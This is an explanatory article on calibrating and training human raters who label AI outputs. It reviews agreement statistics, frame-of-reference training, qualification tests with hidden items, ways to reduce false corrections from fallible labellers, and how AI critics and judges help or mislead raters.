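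The raters then met with a moderator. They went through their disagreements one quality at a time and agreed on how to read the rubric where it was ambiguous. They left the written descriptions unchanged and kept only informal notes of their decisions.

In the main batch, each rater scored 209 recordings. The order differed between raters so that they would not all be tired on the same recordings. The researchers had damaged 57 of the recordings, for instance by adding noise or silence, and did not tell the raters which. The raters never saw the AI judges' scores. A five-minute recording takes about six to eight minutes to score, so a batch of this size could take each rater 21 to 28 hours.

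The raters still disagreed widely. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.15 to 0.08 across the eight qualities, which is about what chance would produce. On clarity of speech, one rater's scores averaged 3.74 and another's averaged 4.85.

Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low agreement to most scores being near the top of the scale, which left few differences for the raters to agree about. That can't be the whole explanation, because scores for interruptions averaged only 3.20, yet alpha was 0.05 and the three raters' scores fell within one point of each other on 17.7% of recordings. The calibration meeting may have helped, but nobody tested uncalibrated raters for comparison. Five recordings could not cover the 13 combinations of accent and calling conditions in the main batch.

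In *I Code or AI Code*, Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight observers of Hong Kong kindergarten classes more preparation. After a two-day course, the observers scored five videos alone, received individual feedback and discussed their scores with a trainer, then repeated the process with five more videos. Two randomly chosen observers scored each of the remaining 77 videos, so the researchers could keep checking their agreement. Weighted kappas ranged from 0.67 to 0.86. The extra training may explain some of the difference from the voice-agent project, but the material and scales also differed.

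### What changed after one round

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) compared raters before and after a calibration workshop. The project examined whether chatbots encourage people who seek mental health support to rely on the AI instead of thinking and coping for themselves. Seven graduate students in clinical psychology and related programmes judged 20 features of the conversations, such as how directive a response was. Three experts had agreed on the reference labels.

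Each student gave up to 400 verdicts, attended a workshop about the disagreements, and then judged a different set of the same size:

| Reviewer | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

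With 400 verdicts in each round, chance could easily move one person's score by six points. Only the two largest gains clearly exceed that, and both came from people who started near the bottom. People who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next even without training, because part of their low score was bad luck.

Badawi and colleagues conclude that the calibration worked. Six gains out of seven suggest that something improved, but the second set may have been easier, or the students may have benefited from practice. A control group that judged both sets without attending the workshop would have shown how much agreement rises anyway.

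A project with too few raters for a control group can test everyone twice before training and once after. If scores rise by three points between the first two tests and by eight between the last two, training probably added about five. The three tests should be equally difficult, or different raters should take them in different orders.

The team excluded the seventh reviewer from the main work. This reviewer's fall of 0.9 points could easily be chance, but they also had the lowest agreement overall. Excluding them raised the group's average agreement in the second round from 77.4% to 78.8%, so the higher figure is partly due to selection rather than training.

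### Agreement without accuracy

The experts in Badawi and colleagues' project also wrote the criteria and the training material, so a student whose labels moved closer to theirs had learned to apply their standard. Employers want this from a rater who enforces a rule. But if the experts were wrong about which responses make people dependent, the student learned that mistake too.

Discussion can raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Suppose three raters are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, so any two agree on 74.5% of yes-or-no items. During a discussion, a confident colleague persuades them to adopt a simple rule that is right 80% of the time. They now agree on every item, but each rater's accuracy has fallen from 85% to 80%.

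Raters can also agree more by learning which scores are typical. In Fong and colleagues' study, an AI model reached a weighted kappa of 0.68 with the human observers, apparently calculated across all ten criteria together, but its scores on the individual criteria correlated with theirs at only 0.03 to 0.44. Observers gave nearly every class a 7 for the absence of negativity and averaged 2.4 for how well teachers developed children's understanding of concepts, so a judge could match many scores without telling a good class from a bad one. To rule this out, an employer should measure agreement on each criterion separately.

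### Frame-of-reference training

Personnel psychologists have studied rater training for decades, mostly with people who assess employees or job applicants. Their best-supported method is frame-of-reference training. According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), it gives raters a performance standard for each quality they will judge. Raters typically practise on examples that experts have scored, then learn how their scores compare. In a calibration round without a trainer, raters may instead have to work out the standard among themselves.

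Bernardin and Buckley proposed the method in 1981 as an alternative to warning raters about common errors, which had produced inconsistent results. A manager who is told that managers rate too generously can lower every score, which corrects the generosity but doesn't help the manager see which employees are better.

In *Rater training for performance appraisal* (1994), Woehr and Huffcutt combined earlier studies to compare four kinds of training. They looked separately at accuracy, leniency and the halo effect, in which one overall impression influences every score. Roch, Woehr and colleagues updated the review in *Rater training revisited* (2012), using more than four times as many studies, and again found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy.

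*Rater training* reports a controlled experiment that tested the parts of the method separately. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback increased the benefit. The training content made raters agree more but did not add to their accuracy. According to the paper, earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easier for training to look effective. An employer with two hours for training should therefore spend most of it on practice with feedback rather than on a presentation.

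*Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training* (2016) tested people immediately after frame-of-reference training and again after two weeks without using it. Trained people gave ratings closer to those of experts than a control group did. As with Badawi and colleagues' students, closeness to expert ratings measures accuracy only if the experts were right.

Frame-of-reference training does not always help. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive this training or none, then had them assess trainees suturing and tying knots. Training had no significant effect on how well the assessment tools worked. The trial may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit, and the surgeons may also have already shared a clear idea of good suturing. Raters judging whether a chatbot is too directive probably have more to learn from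 a common standard.

### Qualification tests and hidden test items

Many employers also test raters before hiring them and hide items with known answers among the real ones. Rashkin and colleagues, who studied AI feedback on short stories, required people to complete a tutorial and pass a quiz on three stories that experts had labelled. After each batch, they looked for raters who worked at unusual speeds or had low agreement, and checked their verdicts by hand. They discarded the work of anyone who failed this check and had other people redo about 360 responses (roughly 6% of the total).

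Mistakes in the answer key can make such tests reject good raters. Suppose a quiz has 20 yes-or-no items, the pass mark is 16, and three of the reference labels are wrong:

| Rater's accuracy | Chance of passing, correct labels | Chance of passing, three wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 56% |
| 70% | 24% | 9% |

The wrong labels exclude almost half the good raters. Lowering the pass mark to 14 would let in 93% of them, but also 37% of the raters who are only 70% accurate. A better solution is to correct the answer key.

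Planting flaws in test items doesn't guarantee a correct answer key. Rashkin and colleagues deleted a sentence from some stories and asked people whether they agreed when an AI model called a story perfect. People agreed for 58% of the intact stories and 42% of those with a missing sentence. On a test that counted every intact story as perfect and every shortened one as flawed, these people would score about 58%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, even though many had reasonable opinions about the stories.

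If raters who do well on the rest of a test mostly reject the label on one item, that label may be wrong. The employer should have a specialist check it before deleting the item, because the label may be correct and the item may contain a falsehood that fools nearly everyone. An item like that is especially useful for testing raters once the specialist has confirmed the answer.

Hidden items also need to resemble the real work. In Sayyad and colleagues' study, raters gave lower clarity scores to all eight of the analysed clips with distorted sound. But the average correlation between two raters' clarity scores was 0.47 with the damaged recordings included and only 0.07 without them. The raters could recognise planted damage but hardly agreed on which ordinary recordings were clearer.

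### What each remedy for wrong labels buys

After hiring, the main problem is false corrections. The table shows what happens when a rater gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no items wrong, if each labeller is wrong 15% of the time and everyone's mistakes are independent.

| Source of feedback | Labels needed | Deserved corrections | False corrections | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 1,000 | 85 | 135 | 61% |
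| Majority of three | 3,000 | 94 | 55 | 37% |
| Majority of five | 5,000 | 97 | 24 | 20% |
| Two labellers, and an equally fallible third if they disagree | 2,255 | 94 | 55 | 37% |
| Two labellers, and a perfect adjudicator if they disagree | 2,255 | 98 | 20 | 17% |
| One labeller, and a second who checks each correction | 1,220 | 72 | 20 | 22% |
| Three labellers, with feedback only if they are unanimous | 3,000 | 61 | 3 | 5% |

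Using the majority label from three labellers removes more than half of the false corrections. It takes three times as many labels as using one labeller, unless the third labeller judges only the items on which the first two disagree.

Checking only the corrections takes far fewer labels, 1,220 in total. A second labeller judges the 220 items on which the rater and the first labeller disagree, without seeing either verdict. The employer corrects the rater only if the second labeller also disagrees with her. This leaves 20 false corrections, fewer than with a majority of five. But the rater won't get some of the corrections she should, and the employer won't find the 15 items on which the rater and the first labeller made the same mistake.

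Requiring all three labellers to agree almost eliminates false corrections. They agree on 62% of items, and the rater gets no feedback on the rest. She misses a third of the deserved corrections she would have received under a majority vote. But 61% of the corrections based on split votes would have been false, which is no better than relying on a single labeller.

The drawback is that unanimous items tend to be easy. In the earlier example, confident falsehoods make labellers wrong on 55% of hard items but only 5% of easy ones. Hard items make up a fifth of all items but only 7% of the unanimous ones. The rater therefore gets most of her feedback on items she would probably have judged correctly without it.

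Worse, the labels on the hard items that remain are wrong 65% of the time, compared with 55% for a single labeller. When most people believe a falsehood, three labellers who agree are more likely to all believe it than to all reject it. If a rater were 95% accurate on both kinds of item, 47% of the corrections she received would be false, far more than her employer might expect from the 5% in the table.

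Adjudication can supply the missing practice on hard items. In the same example, two labellers disagree on 175 of 1,000 items, 99 of them hard. If a specialist settles these disagreements by checking sources, the employer gets a set of hard items with trustworthy answers. The specialist still won't see the 60 or so hard items on which both labellers made the same mistake, so it is worth also giving the specialist a random sample of items on which the labellers agreed.

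Raters can practise on planted flaws without a vote to settle the right answer, as long as someone confirms that each flaw is real. In *EduPanel*, a study of teaching videos, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted 34 wrong scores among an AI judge's ratings, then discarded eight because people could not clearly tell from the video that the scores were wrong. An employer can choose flaws that raters often miss, but should change them regularly so that raters don't just learn to recognise the planted ones.

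Explanations help a rater reject false corrections. If she is told that "the cited article does not exist", she can search for the article, whereas "incorrect" gives her nothing to check. Suppose that explanations let the 90% accurate rater recognise two-thirds of the false corrections from a single labeller. That would leave 45 she might believe, and 35% of her remaining corrections would be false, about the same as with a majority of three. The labeller would have to write only 220 explanations. Explanations work best when the rater can verify them, because a persuasive argument for a wrong label could do more harm than the label alone.

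When labellers disagree and nobody can resolve the disagreement, the employer can tell the rater that opinions were divided instead of marking her right or wrong. The employer can do the same for items where people want different things from an AI model.

Beginners can learn a good deal from cheap labels because most of the corrections they get from a single labeller are right. As raters improve, the employer should give fewer corrections and spend more on each one.

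### Help from AI models

AI models can also point out problems that raters have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. It caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also invented some. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, so a similar tool could help employers choose which reference labels to recheck.

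Dong and colleagues tested how raters respond to AI advice that is sometimes wrong. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. After scoring everything alone, they saw an AI judge's scores and reasons. They rated how far they agreed with each AI score and could revise their own. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some of its scores were deliberate errors. The final analysis included 26 of these errors, each off by at least two points.

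On items where the researchers had not altered the AI's score, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, one researcher had set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which may have pulled those scores towards the AI's. When Dong and colleagues used the experts' own blind scores as the reference, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Nobody rated the videos a second time without AI, so some of this smaller gain may have come from rating them again.

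When experts saw the AI's advice, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.38 to 0.50. This does not show that their judgement improved, because people who see the same advice tend to agree more whether it is right or wrong. Dong and colleagues nevertheless treat the rise as independent evidence that the AI helped experts judge more consistently.

The experts clearly flagged 44% of the planted errors by rating their agreement with the score 1 or 2 out of 5. They also flagged 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, flagging 55% of those that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. If one AI score in ten contained an error like the planted ones, about a third of the experts' flags would be right.

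The experts usually did not copy the errors they failed to flag. They revised their own scores in 21% of the 312 cases with a planted error, and 17% of those revisions moved towards the wrong score and away from the reference. That is about 11 cases, or less than 4% of the total. The experts were also reluctant to follow good advice, revising only 17% of their scores when the AI was right.

The order of the task probably protected the experts, because each recorded a score before seeing the AI's. An expert who then left that score unchanged kept an independent judgement. A rater who sees the AI's answer first may accept it simply because she has no judgement of her own to compare it with.

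The AI was most valuable when it flagged something all the experts had missed. One biology video said that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of meiosis, but they copy it earlier. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation, though one admitted not knowing the subject well enough to judge. A majority vote would have approved the mistake, however many similar experts took part.

AI judges also miss problems. When Sayyad and colleagues distorted the sound in eight clips, the human raters' average clarity score fell by at least a point on every clip, but the AI judge's clarity score did not fall on any of them. The AI judge lowered its scores for natural delivery on four clips, although the human raters did not. People and AI models can miss different problems, so comparing their separate judgments can reveal labels that need another check.

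That benefit disappears if labellers see the AI's answer before they decide. If three people accept the same mistaken suggestion, they will produce a unanimous wrong label, and their agreement will make it look reliable to the employer. Labellers should record a verdict before they see the AI's, and the employer should keep both the original and revised verdicts.
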